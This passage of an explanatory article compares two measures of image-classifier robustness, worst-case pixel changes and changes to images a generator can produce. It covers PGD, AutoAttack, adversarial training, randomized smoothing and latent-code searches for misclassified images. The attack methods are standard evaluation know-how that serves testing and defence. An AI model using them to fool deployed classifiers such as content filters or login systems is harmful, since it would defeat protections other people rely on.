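# Robustness on Realistic Generated Images and Robustness to Arbitrary Pixel Changes as Measures of Safety

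## Two ways to measure a classifier's robustness

An image classifier is a program that gives an image one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. Classifiers are usually judged by their clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that they label correctly. A network with high clean accuracy can still mislabel an image after carefully chosen pixel changes that are too faint for a person to see. This weakness became widely known in 2013, when researchers demonstrated it. An adversarial example is an input chosen so that the classifier gets it wrong, although its true label is clear.

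Robustness is resistance to such changes. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) lists some situations where a lack of it could cause harm: a new camera lens, different lighting, successive frames of a video, and an attempt to fool a face-recognition login. The video frames are photographs of real scenes, but someone attacking the login may be able to submit any array of numbers the system accepts. Researchers have therefore built two kinds of measure. One counts every small change to the pixels, even if no camera would record the resulting image, and the other counts only changes that result in an image a learned generative model can produce.

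### Images as points

A greyscale image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a list of 784 numbers. A colour image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three values each, or 3,072 numbers. If each number is a coordinate, an image is a point in a space of 784 or 3,072 dimensions. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) scales the values to run from 0 to 1, so every possible image lies inside a cube with sides of length one. Most points in that cube look like television static, but the classifier, written f, still gives each of them a label.

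A change to an image is then a step from one point to another, and a norm is a rule for measuring the step's length. This literature mostly uses two norms. The l2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. Brightening all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 is a step of length 0.1 in l-infinity and 2.8 in l2, while brightening one pixel by 0.1 is a step of length 0.1 in both. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, used the same contrast to criticize l-infinity for ignoring how many pixels change, which a human viewer notices. Defenders of l-infinity reason that digital devices round off small differences in each pixel anyway. Neither norm is a good model of what people see, so a limit on the norm only approximates the requirement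 that the picture still look the same.

The second kind of measure needs a generator, a learned model g that turns a latent code z into an image g(z). The code is a short list of numbers, usually drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) used codes of 100 numbers to produce 64-by-64-pixel colour images of house numbers. Each image has 12,288 coordinates, so the generator's output fills only a very thin part of the space of all images that size. The support of g is the set of all images it can produce, however unlikely.

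Real photographs seem to occupy a thin set too. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, estimated how many independent directions of variation the standard datasets have locally. Three estimation methods gave between 13 and 38 for MNIST and between 9 and 32 for CIFAR-10. The estimates for each dataset differ by a factor of about three, but all are far below the number of pixel values per image (784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10). Mathematicians call a smooth thin set like this a manifold, and many papers speak of "on-manifold" and "off-manifold" changes. The supplement to *DRIFT* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, gives the usual picture, in which a small change near any real image splits into a part that runs along the set and a part that points away from it. A generator's support is a learned approximation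 to that set, so it may leave out parts of the set or include images outside it.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes two ways that attacks use a generative model. Some use it to produce the small disturbance that the attacker adds to a photograph, and others use it to produce the whole image. The result has to lie in the support only when the model produces the whole image.

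### Three distances

For an image x = g(z), which the generator g produces from a code z, Fawzi and colleagues defined three distances from x to a change in the classifier's label.

The unconstrained distance is the length of the smallest pixel change of any kind that alters the prediction:

r_unc(x) = min ‖r‖ such that f(x + r) ≠ f(x)

The in-distribution distance, in their terms, is the length of the smallest pixel change that alters the prediction and ends at another image in the generator's range:

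r_in(x) = min ‖g(z + r) − x‖ such that f(g(z + r)) ≠ f(x)

The latent distance is the smallest change to the code itself:

r_Z = min ‖r‖₂ such that f(g(z + r)) ≠ f(g(z))

Resistance in the sense of r_unc is pixel robustness, and resistance in the sense of r_in is on-support robustness.

With the same norm for both, r_unc(x) can never exceed r_in(x), because r_unc(x) is the size of the smallest pixel change that alters the label, and moving from x to any differently labeled image x′ in the support is one such change. This holds for any classifier and generator. It doesn't show how far apart the two distances are, though theorems limit the gap for suitably built classifiers.

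At each image in the support, a classifier that withstands every pixel change up to some size also withstands every on-support change up to that size. The converse is false. Both statements apply only when the two size limits are equal. A latent search, which looks for misclassified images by varying the code, may change the pixels by far more than a pixel test would allow, and the inequality then doesn't help compare the scores.

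r_in requires the altered image to lie in the support, but it measures the straight-line distance from the original image, even if that line leaves the support. Fawzi and colleagues illustrated their definitions with a generator that maps a single number to a point on a circle, g(z) = (cos 2πz, sin 2πz). Opposite points on that circle are 2 apart in a straight line, which is the distance r_in uses, and about 3.14 apart along the circle.

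r_Z has no similar ordering relative to the other two distances, because it is measured in the units of the code. It is useful because codes often capture meaningful features such as lighting or the shape of an object, so a small r_Z means that a modest change in those features is enough to alter the label. But replacing the generator with one that halves each code and then works as before doubles r_Z without changing the images, the classifier or the other two distances.

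### A classifier that makes no errors on its data

r_in and r_unc can differ even in two dimensions. Suppose the generator is g(z) = (z, 0), with z drawn from the standard normal distribution. Each "image" is then a point (x1, x2) with x2 = 0, so the support is the horizontal axis. The true label is the sign of z, and the classifier returns the sign of x1 + 10·x2.

On the data, x2 is zero, so the classifier predicts from the sign of x1 and makes no mistakes. The point (1, 0) has the label "plus". Changing its prediction while staying on the axis requires moving it to the origin, so r_in = 1, and here r_Z = 1 as well. If the point can leave the axis, it has a shorter route to the classifier's boundary, the line x1 + 10·x2 = 0, which has a shallow slope and passes just below it. The nearest point on the boundary is roughly (0.99, −0.10), so r_unc = 1/√101, or about 0.10, a tenth of r_in. In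 the l-infinity norm, r_unc is 1/11, or about 0.09, while r_in is still 1.

If 1,000 replaces the 10, r_unc shrinks to 0.001. Clean accuracy stays at 100% and r_in stays at 1, so no amount of test data from the axis could reveal the difference. Tanay and Griffin proved the general version for linear classifiers. Tilting the boundary along a direction in which the data do not vary changes no data point's label, and it can bring the boundary as close to the data as one likes. A similar result holds when the data vary slightly in that direction. In one of their calculations, the variance in the extra direction was a millionth of the variance in the useful one, and tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle relabelled 0.2% of the data.

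In the example, the weight of 10 on the coordinate that carries no information would be left over from the random value it had before training. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, adjusts each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. Here that input is always zero, so the weight never changes. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that this happens in small neural networks whose data lie only in a flat slice of the input space. The weights pointing out of the slice stay at their starting values, and under certain conditions a small step in those directions flips the prediction.

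A starting weight of 10 would be unusual, but many small ones add up. If the toy classifier has 3,000 unused coordinates with leftover weights of 0.1 each, instead of the single 10, r_unc at the same starting point is 0.18 in l2 and 0.003 in l-infinity. Melamed and colleagues found that smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights during training, make the network more robust in these directions. Haldar and colleagues dispute how much the leftover weights explain, because in that setting their influence fades if training runs to convergence. They attribute the vulnerability to random offsets between clusters of data in the unused directions, which training does learn. They concede that real training always stops before convergence, so the leftover weights remain a factor in practice.

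### From distances to scores

The size of the smallest change that alters the label is measured for a single image, so a score for a whole classifier has to combine results from many images. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) averages this size over all images. It is now more common to fix a maximum size, conventionally written ε, and report robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly after the worst change of at most that size.

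Average distance and robust accuracy can rank classifiers differently. Suppose two classifiers label the same four test images correctly. One has a distance of 2 on every image, and the other has distances of 0.1, 0.1, 3.9 and 3.9, so both average 2. At ε = 1, the first has a robust accuracy of 100% and the second 50%. At ε = 3, the first falls to 0% and the second stays at 50%. Robust accuracy depends on the chosen ε, so a single figure gives only one point on the curve of accuracy against ε.

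Bastani and colleagues proposed reporting two numbers. Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs whose distance to a changed prediction is at most ε. Adversarial severity is the average distance among those inputs, and a smaller value is worse because the failures lie closer to the inputs. They prioritized frequency, arguing that a network with a low frequency is robust most of the time, and *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) repeats that advice. The classifier in the two-dimensional example has 100% clean accuracy. With ε = 0.1, its prediction stays the same under every on-support change for 92% of the data, but under every pixel change for only about 31%.

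All of these are worst-case quantities, because a single bad direction is enough to give an image a bad score, however many other directions are harmless. An average-case score measures how often the classifier errs when the changes aren't chosen to fool it. Hendrycks and Dietterich's *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) builds such a score from 75 corruptions of ordinary photographs, designed without reference to any particular classifier. It contrasts this score with the lowest accuracy that small changes tailored to the classifier can cause. Taken literally, its formula for that lowest accuracy uses one change for the entire test set. The usual test is harsher because it uses the worst change for each image separately, as in the formula for adversarial risk in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022).

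The gap between worst-case and average robustness grows quickly with dimension. In the plane, about a fifth of the points within 0.2 of (1, 0) lie on the wrong side of the boundary, so random noise would soon find one. If we pad the example to 784 coordinates without changing the classifier, a random step of length 0.2 typically moves only about 0.007 toward or away from the boundary, and crossing it takes 14 times that. Random testing would practically never find the failure, but an attacker who knows the classifier's weights would find it immediately.

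Published figures for worst-case robustness are nearly always estimates. According to *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), computing this robustness exactly means solving an NP-hard problem, which has no known efficient general solution, at every test point. Researchers instead run an attack, which searches for a step that changes the label. An attack can show that a step of some length works but can't rule out a shorter one, so a weak attack makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Bastani and colleagues found an example on MNIST. A network retrained on the output of one search algorithm looked more robust under that algorithm but no more robust under a more accurate one. A certificate avoids the problem by proving that no change in a defined set alters the prediction.

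Searching the support is even harder. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, pointed out that such a search adjusts the code while the size limit applies to the image, so it can't use the standard method of pulling an oversized step back inside the limit. Some of the difference between published on-support and pixel scores may therefore come from the weaker search on the support.

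### Changed predictions, errors and unlikely images

None of the three distances uses a true label. Fawzi and colleagues noted that this is convenient, because the distances can be computed for generated images that nobody has labelled. But it also means that r_in and r_unc measure the distance to a change in the prediction even when the prediction should change. In the example, the on-support route from (1, 0) ends just past the origin, where the true label is "minus" and the classifier correctly returns "minus", so r_in = 1 is the distance to a correct change in the prediction.

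Zhang and colleagues used a stricter definition. They assumed a ground-truth function that labels every possible image, and counted a failure only where the classifier disagrees with it. This raises the on-support figure in the example from 92% to 100%, because the classifier is never wrong on the axis. The pixel figure depends on the true label away from the axis, where there are no data. If the true label is the sign of x1, the point just below (0.99, −0.10) is a real error and the figure remains 31%. Haldar and colleagues showed the same contrast with an MNIST digit 5 that a network came to label as 3. A change that stayed within the set of plausible digits altered the digit's shape, while a change that left that set altered a few background pixels, and a person would still read a 5.

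Membership of the support is also a much weaker condition than it sounds, because a normal distribution gives some probability density to every code, however extreme, and the definition of r_in admits them all. In the example, the point (6, 0) is in the support, though a value that far from zero turns up about twice in a billion draws. *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models* (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, 2020) reports this problem on MNIST, where latent searches pushed codes into regions that the generator had never been trained on. To reduce it, the researchers shrank each code towards the centre, where codes are more probable, before starting the search. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, roughly half of the altered images found after mild shrinking still had visible defects, even though their codes were more probable than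 the ones the search had started from. A probable code therefore does not guarantee a realistic image, although stronger shrinking did give better images.

The toy classifier has a clean accuracy of 100%, an on-support distance of 1 and a pixel distance of 0.10. All three measurements are correct, but somebody deciding whether to rely on the classifier has to know which of them counts as evidence of safety. Some researchers would use the pixel distance, because a guarantee against every small change covers the changes nobody thought of. Others would use the on-support distance, because they think a system that only ever receives realistic images should be judged by its behaviour on those. A third group would accept neither distance until someone has worked out who might attack the deployed system, what they could alter, and which accidents it will encounter.

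## The case for worst-case pixel changes

The pixel test assumes very little. Running it requires the classifier, some labelled test images, a norm and a size limit ε, but no decision about which images the world contains. An on-support test requires that decision because it needs a generator, and a different generator can give the same classifier a different score. If the generator never produces some faint texture, an on-support test can't find a failure that the texture causes, whereas the pixel test allows every texture that fits within the limit.

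The case for worst-case pixel changes is clearest when an attacker controls the file. Someone who uploads an image to a content filter can set every pixel value, and the result doesn't have to look like it came from a camera or a generator. With the toy classifier with the tilted boundary, an attacker who can leave the support has to move an image only a tenth as far to change its label. How often real attackers use faint pixel changes depends on the system.

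The permitted set is also exact, so anyone can check whether an altered image stays within the limit by subtracting the original from it. Checking whether an image lies in a generator's support generally requires searching for a code that produces it, and a failed search doesn't prove that no such code exists. The size of the limit is less principled, since researchers keep to standard values largely by convention, so that they can compare results. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* uses 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, both in l-infinity, and work on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, usually uses 4/255.

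A certificate proves that no change of length r or less alters the prediction. Because r_unc never exceeds r_in, this proof also covers every realistic image within r, including those from future generators.

The maintainers of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for this kind of robustness, also cite work in which robustness to bounded pixel changes helped researchers adapt a network to new tasks, interpret it, or make it resist kinds of change it wasn't trained on. These uses are good reasons to train robust networks, but they don't make the score a measure of safety.

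### From a pixel limit to a score

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 lets each of an image's 3,072 values rise or fall by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. A value of 120, for example, can become any of the 17 whole numbers from 112 to 128. A single test image therefore has up to 17^3072 permitted versions, a number with almost 3,800 digits, which is too many to test one by one.

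Researchers search this set with projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attack uses a loss L, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the true label y. It starts from the test image plus a small random change and then repeats one update:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(f(x_t), y)) )

The gradient ∇L shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it slightly would increase the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves by the same step α. The operator Π then pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original or left the valid range. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses ten steps of 2/255 to attack training images. Four steps in the same direction move a value from its original level to the limit of 8/255, and the other six allow it to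 move back if the gradient changes sign.

Keeping only the sign suits the l-infinity norm, under which each value can move the full distance regardless of the others. Suppose a classifier adds up the 3,072 values with weights of 0.01 or −0.01. If every value moves by 8/255 in the direction that increases the total, the total rises by 0.96. Moves of the same size in random directions typically change the total by only 0.017, because most of them cancel.

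PGD can fail even when a network is not robust. The step size may be wrong, or the network's gradients may be close to zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow. To reduce this risk, most researchers now run AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks with fixed settings. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) traces AutoAttack's popularity to a 2019 checklist in which Carlini and colleagues advised evaluators to use diverse attacks and verify that each had converged.

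Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the ordinary loss, and the other pushes the image towards particular wrong classes. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that moves the image across the classifier's decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It needs only the classifier's output scores, so flat gradients don't stop it. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

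RobustBench publishes this score and clean accuracy for each listed model. An ordinarily trained network on the CIFAR-10 list has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%. Four defences published in 2019 and 2020 were proposed as protection against adversarial examples, but a standard test showed that they gave almost none. Each has a robust accuracy below 2%, although it labels at least 89% of unaltered images correctly.

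A stronger attack can still lower an AutoAttack score. One defence, MeanSparse, scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 until a modified PGD attack lowered that to 73.10%. Another fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators reused adversarial examples made against the network it was built on. RobustBench lists the best known figure in a separate column and invites adaptive attacks, which evaluators design for a particular defence.

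The leaderboard also excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimization loop while classifying, because adaptive attacks often break them (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*). Its scores are therefore comparable within a limited family of classifiers.

### Adversarial training and the current scores

Nearly all the leading models rely on adversarial training, which puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

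min over θ of Σ max L(f_θ(x′), y), where the maximum is over all x′ within ε of x

PGD approximates the inner maximum for each batch of images, and the optimizer then updates the weights on the attacked batch. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that each update with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. Madry and colleagues' 2018 method, which later methods followed, has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

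The highest CIFAR-10 score under the standard suite appears to be 74.97%, with a clean accuracy of 95.76%. Wu, Song and colleagues reported it at AAAI in 2025, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. The best standard result from 2026 is 72.03%, which Huang and colleagues reached in February with a smaller network and a shorter training run.

The highest ImageNet score appears to be older still. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached 71.0% at 4/255 in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, when the previous best was 59.6%. Huang and colleagues' best ImageNet result is 56.42%, from a network with less than a tenth as many parameters.

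The leaderboard is out of date and lacks the highest scores on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In July, Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) surveyed 186 of its models and found none newer than 2024. The top ImageNet model in that survey scores 62.12%, well below Wang and colleagues' figure. It is also a MeanSparse model, so a stronger attack might lower its score, as one did on CIFAR-10. In June, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked Bartoldson and colleagues' network first on CIFAR-10, with a score RobustBench lists as 73.71%.

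More training images account for much of the recent gain, and on CIFAR-10 most of those images are synthetic. Wu and colleagues trained one network on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 images and images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. The network's accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 56.85% with real images alone and 73.77% with nine generated images for every real one. Most of the remaining gain came from using a larger network and training it longer. Their base network scored 71.31% under AutoAttack after 2,000 passes through the training data, and a larger network trained for 10,000 passes reached the record.

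Wang and colleagues used more than a billion captioned images from the web and a network with a billion parameters. To reduce computation, they did most of the training on shrunken images with weak attacks, then finished with a short stage on full-size images with stronger attacks. The run still took about twelve times the computing power of the previous best. Huang and colleagues found a less compute-intensive improvement by training the classifier to match some of a diffusion model's internal features, which added 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 points on ImageNet.

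Some of the leading classifiers on this test learned from a generator's images during training. The test itself still needs no model of the world, because the attacks that produced the score could use any pixel change within the limit.

Further scaling may not raise CIFAR-10 scores much. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted from a large set of training runs that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, partly because some attacked images no longer fit their labels. They estimated that matching human performance with their methods would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the time. The estimate applies to the networks and training methods of 2024, and Wu and colleagues have since raised the score by about a point with a different type of network.

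Making a model robust also tends to lower its clean accuracy. Bunzel compared adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same architecture and found average losses of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. That loss affects every user of a deployed system, while the extra robustness helps only when someone attacks it. Putting more emphasis on robustness in training doesn't always increase it, either. Raising the weight on robust relative to clean performance in Wu and colleagues' training loss from 2 to 6 cut clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%, while robust accuracy stayed near 71% and ended slightly lower.

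In September 2026, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues reported a higher figure, 76.63% on CIFAR-10, in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, but they used a different test. Their network, trained without adversarial examples, starts each classification from a random internal state. Because this gives the attacker a different gradient on every run, they used a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 runs. They warn that the figure isn't directly comparable with leaderboard scores. Earlier randomized defences have often failed against adaptive attacks, so this one needs more outside testing before it counts as a record.

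### Certificates from random noise

One CIFAR-10 network listed on RobustBench withstands AutoAttack on 32.64% of test images, and its designers proved robustness for 32.24%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. But it labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

Randomized smoothing gives certificates for much larger networks because the proof doesn't depend on how the network works inside. To classify an image x, the method makes many copies of it and adds separate random noise, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value in each copy. The network f labels each copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label.

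Let p be the probability that f gives this top label to a noisy copy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that, if p is above one half, no pixel change shorter than r in l2 can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because a normally distributed quantity has a 99% chance of being less than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

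The formula can be derived from the case of a flat boundary. Suppose f changes its label at a plane that lies a distance d from x. Only noise perpendicular to the plane can change the label, so f keeps its label with probability Φ(d/σ). If σ is 0.5 and that probability is 0.99, the plane must be 1.16 away. If an attacker moves x that far towards the plane, noisy copies fall equally often on both sides and neither label has a majority. Cohen and colleagues showed that no other f with the same probability at x can lose its majority after a smaller change, so the radius holds for a boundary of any shape.

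The exact value of p is unknown, so the certifier estimates it from the noisy copies and uses a cautious lower bound. The certificate then holds with a stated probability, such as 99.9%. Using a lower bound also limits the radius. Even if 100,000 copies all receive the same label, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 1.9 when σ is 0.5. More noise would raise this limit, but it also obscures the image, and σ = 0.5 already shifts a typical pixel value by a large part of its range.

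The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so whoever deploys it has to run the network many times for each image. Huang and colleagues note that certified defences tend to be slow in use or less robust to attack than adversarially trained networks. The standard smoothing method treats all pixel directions alike, though some variants add noise mainly along directions in which the data vary.

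### Ordinary changes are large in norm

Critics of the pixel test object that realistic changes to a photograph are far larger than these radii. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 values. Brightening all of them by a tenth of the range, ignoring any that reach the maximum, moves the image by 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39, in l2. That is 33 times the radius of 1.16, yet the picture is only a little lighter and still easy to recognise. In l-infinity the same change is 25.5 levels, more than six times the usual ImageNet limit of 4.

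A larger σ can't close the gap. With p at 0.99, a radius of 39 would need noise with a standard deviation almost 17 times the range of pixel values, and no classifier could recognize an image with that much noise.

Because of the mismatch, it matters less that a certificate covers every realistic image within its radius. At this image size, very few realistic images are that close to the original. Raising every value by one level out of 255 moves the image a distance of 1.5, which is already outside the radius. Two photographs of a motionless scene are also too far apart if their values typically differ by one level, which noise in the camera's sensor could easily cause. CIFAR-10 images have fewer values, so the same radius covers a uniform change of five levels. An l-infinity limit of 4/255 allows any change of up to four levels at every pixel, whatever the size of the image.

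Defenders can answer that the test sets a minimum standard. If an attacker can edit the file, a classifier that fails after an invisible change is unsafe, even if it handles brighter light well. Researchers also measure natural changes separately. RobustBench includes scores on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* treats bounded pixel changes and natural variation in different parts. This answer works for systems that accept files from strangers, but it is weaker where nobody can alter the pixels, because a failure that only a deliberate search can find may never happen there by chance.

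A bolder reply is that robustness to small changes carries over to other changes, and there is evidence that training on one set of pixel changes helps with another. Wang and colleagues trained their ImageNet network only against l-infinity changes, but it also kept 70.4% accuracy under l2 changes of length 2, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier network trained the same way. A length of 2 is about a twentieth of the brightening step, though, so the result doesn't show that the network would withstand ordinary changes in lighting.

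Defenders could also apply the pixel test to brightened images. If the smoothed classifier gives the same label with p = 0.99 at 17 evenly spaced points between the original image and the brightened one, the certified regions together cover every uniform brightening up to a tenth of the range. This method works for one kind of change, but the number of certificates multiplies with each kind added. Four independent changes that each needed 17 points would require more than 83,000 combinations per test image, each with its own set of noisy copies.

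The tester would also have to choose the four changes. That choice is a small model of the world, so the pixel test would lose the main advantage its defenders claim, which is that it needs no such model.

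## The case for testing on images a generator can produce

Supporters of on-support testing agree that a tester needs some model of the world, but they would rather learn it from data than choose a handful of changes by hand. They start from the classifier's job, which for a stop-sign detector is to recognise every stop sign, including those unlike any in the test set.

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, turned this requirement into a definition. They assumed an oracle o that labels any realistic image as people would. They called a realistic image x an unrestricted adversarial example for a classifier f if f(x) ≠ o(x). The pixel test counts only some of these images, because it also requires x to lie within ε of a correctly classified test image. Someone trying to fool a self-driving car could put stickers on an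 existing stop sign or manufacture a new sign with a different font or size. A photograph of the new sign may not be within ε of any test image.

Ordinary changes in lighting can also take an image far from the test set, as the brightening example showed. To cover such changes, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* defines robustness with a learned model G(x, δ), which takes a photograph x and a setting δ, such as the severity of the weather, and returns the photograph under those conditions. A tester can then search over δ instead of over pixels.

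Another argument is that most pixel changes never occur. CIFAR-10 images vary in at most 32 independent directions out of 3,072, according to the estimates of local variation described earlier. A pixel change in a random direction would then have only about 1% of its squared length in the directions in which real images vary. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* that standard certificates largely cover changes that nobody sees in practice.

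The stop-sign argument is a reason to add images to the test, not to remove any. Song and colleagues' definition still counts it as a failure when a classifier mislabels a faintly altered photograph, because the photograph looks realistic to people. Someone persuaded only by the stop-sign argument would therefore run both tests. The argument about unused directions is a reason to remove some images, but dropping the pixel test requires the further claim that the deployed system will never receive images altered in those directions.

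### Searching a generator's codes

Zhao, Dua and Singh's *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes an early form of latent search. A network called an inverter converts a test image into a code, and the program tries random codes in a thin shell around that code. If the classifier gives all the resulting images the original label, the program moves out to a slightly larger shell. Once some labels change, it returns the image with a changed label whose code is closest to the original image's code. The distance between these two codes is an upper estimate of the latent distance r_Z.

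Song and colleagues built new images from scratch instead of starting from test images. They used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. Their generator g(z, y) takes a code z and a label y, so a tester can request a digit 3 and vary its style by changing z. An auxiliary classifier c learns to label both real and generated images, and the generator's training favours images that c assigns to the requested class.

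To find an image that people would label y_source but the classifier f labels y_target, they minimized this loss over z:

L(z) = −log f(y_target | g(z, y_source)) + λ1 · (1/m) Σ max(|z_i − z_i⁰| − ε, 0) − λ2 · log c(y_source | g(z, y_source))

Here f(y | x) and c(y | x) are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to label y, m is the number of entries in the code, and z⁰ is a random starting code. The term with f falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong label. The term with λ1 penalizes any movement of an entry beyond ε from its starting value. Without this penalty, the search might end at the same image every time. The penalty also keeps the search among fairly probable codes, because z⁰ is an ordinary random draw. The term with λ2 falls as the auxiliary classifier becomes more confident that the image still shows the requested class.

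In one attack on an MNIST classifier, ε was 0.1 and λ1 was 50. If the entries go beyond the free range by 0.1 on average, the penalty is 5, which is as much as the first term falls when the target label's probability rises from 0.7% to nearly 100%. The search therefore had to find failures close to its random starting codes. After 500 gradient steps, the program checked whether f gave the target label, and if not, it drew a new code and started again. Song and colleagues set λ2 to zero in all their MNIST attacks, so in those runs only the generator's training kept the digit matched to its label.

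An image built from scratch may not show the class the tester requested, so people had to check. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, either chose a label for each image or marked it invalid, and the majority decided. On real MNIST digits, the workers' votes matched the official labels 99.6% of the time. The attack counted as a success if f gave the wrong label and the workers gave the requested one.

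The targets included three adversarially trained networks, one of which was Madry and colleagues' MNIST network. The comparison figures come from attacks with small limits on pixel changes.

| Data | Clean accuracy | Success of pixel attack | Success of latent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| CelebA (faces, labelled male or female) | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% |

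The two success rates measure different things. The pixel attack's rate is the share of test images on which it fooled the network. Latent search's rate is the share of misclassified generated images that the workers assigned to the requested class. The program kept drawing codes until it found a misclassified image, so the 85.2% rate for MNIST is not the share of generated digits that the network mislabels. It does show that someone with the generator could collect thousands of valid failures from a network that small pixel changes rarely fooled.

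Two other MNIST networks came with certificates against l-infinity changes of up to 0.1. Kolter and Wong's certificate guaranteed that such changes could fool their network on at most 5.8% of the images. When Song and colleagues searched for new digits that each network misclassified, the workers confirmed the requested label for 88.8% of those found for Kolter and Wong's network and 86.6% of those found for the network by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang. These results don't contradict the certificates, which cover only small changes to particular images. The workers confirmed only about half of the labels for the digit 1, but more than 80% for every other digit.

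A pixel attack can reach similar success rates if allowed larger changes. With a limit of 0.31, PGD fooled Raghunathan and colleagues' network 86.0% of the time. But when people saw one of these altered digits beside a real one, they identified the altered one 92.9% of the time. They identified digits from the latent search 76.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The generated digits therefore looked more natural, though people could still usually tell them from real ones.

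Most of these failures came from quirks of the network under attack, much as in a pixel attack, rather than from especially hard digits. Song and colleagues tested other classifiers on the valid failures from Madry and colleagues' network, and those classifiers labelled between 77.1% and 95.1% of the images correctly. Latent search is still a worst-case test, so it may find realistic images that the system would almost never encounter by chance.

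Song and colleagues also showed that their framework includes the pixel test. If the generator only returns stored test images and the attacker may add bounded noise to them, the search reduces to something like PGD. Choosing the pixel test therefore means choosing a very simple generator.

Checking labels by hand takes a lot of work. The MNIST attack on Madry and colleagues' network produced 100 images for each of 90 pairs of digits, which required 45,000 judgements. Researchers have since tried to standardize this step. *SCOOTER* (2025) sets out a procedure for human evaluation and applies it to three diffusion-based attacks. Diffusion models have replaced GANs in much of this work. *ScoreAdv* (2025) faults GANs for poor image quality and mode collapse, a training failure in which the generator produces only a few kinds of image.

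### Searching through captions

A tester with a text-to-image generator can vary the caption instead of the code. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) presents an automatic search of this kind. It borrows the idea of a stress test, which puts a system under conditions that are harsher than usual but that it is still supposed to handle. For a classifier, that means images that look clearly different from the test set but belong to the same domain and keep their labels.

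If the label is "dragonfly", the search starts from the caption "a photo of a dragonfly". A language model writes ten variants, each of which adds something else to the scene, alters a visible property of the dragonfly, or changes the setting. The word "dragonfly" has to stay. Another language model then computes the perplexity of each caption:

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(w_i | w_1, …, w_{i−1}) )

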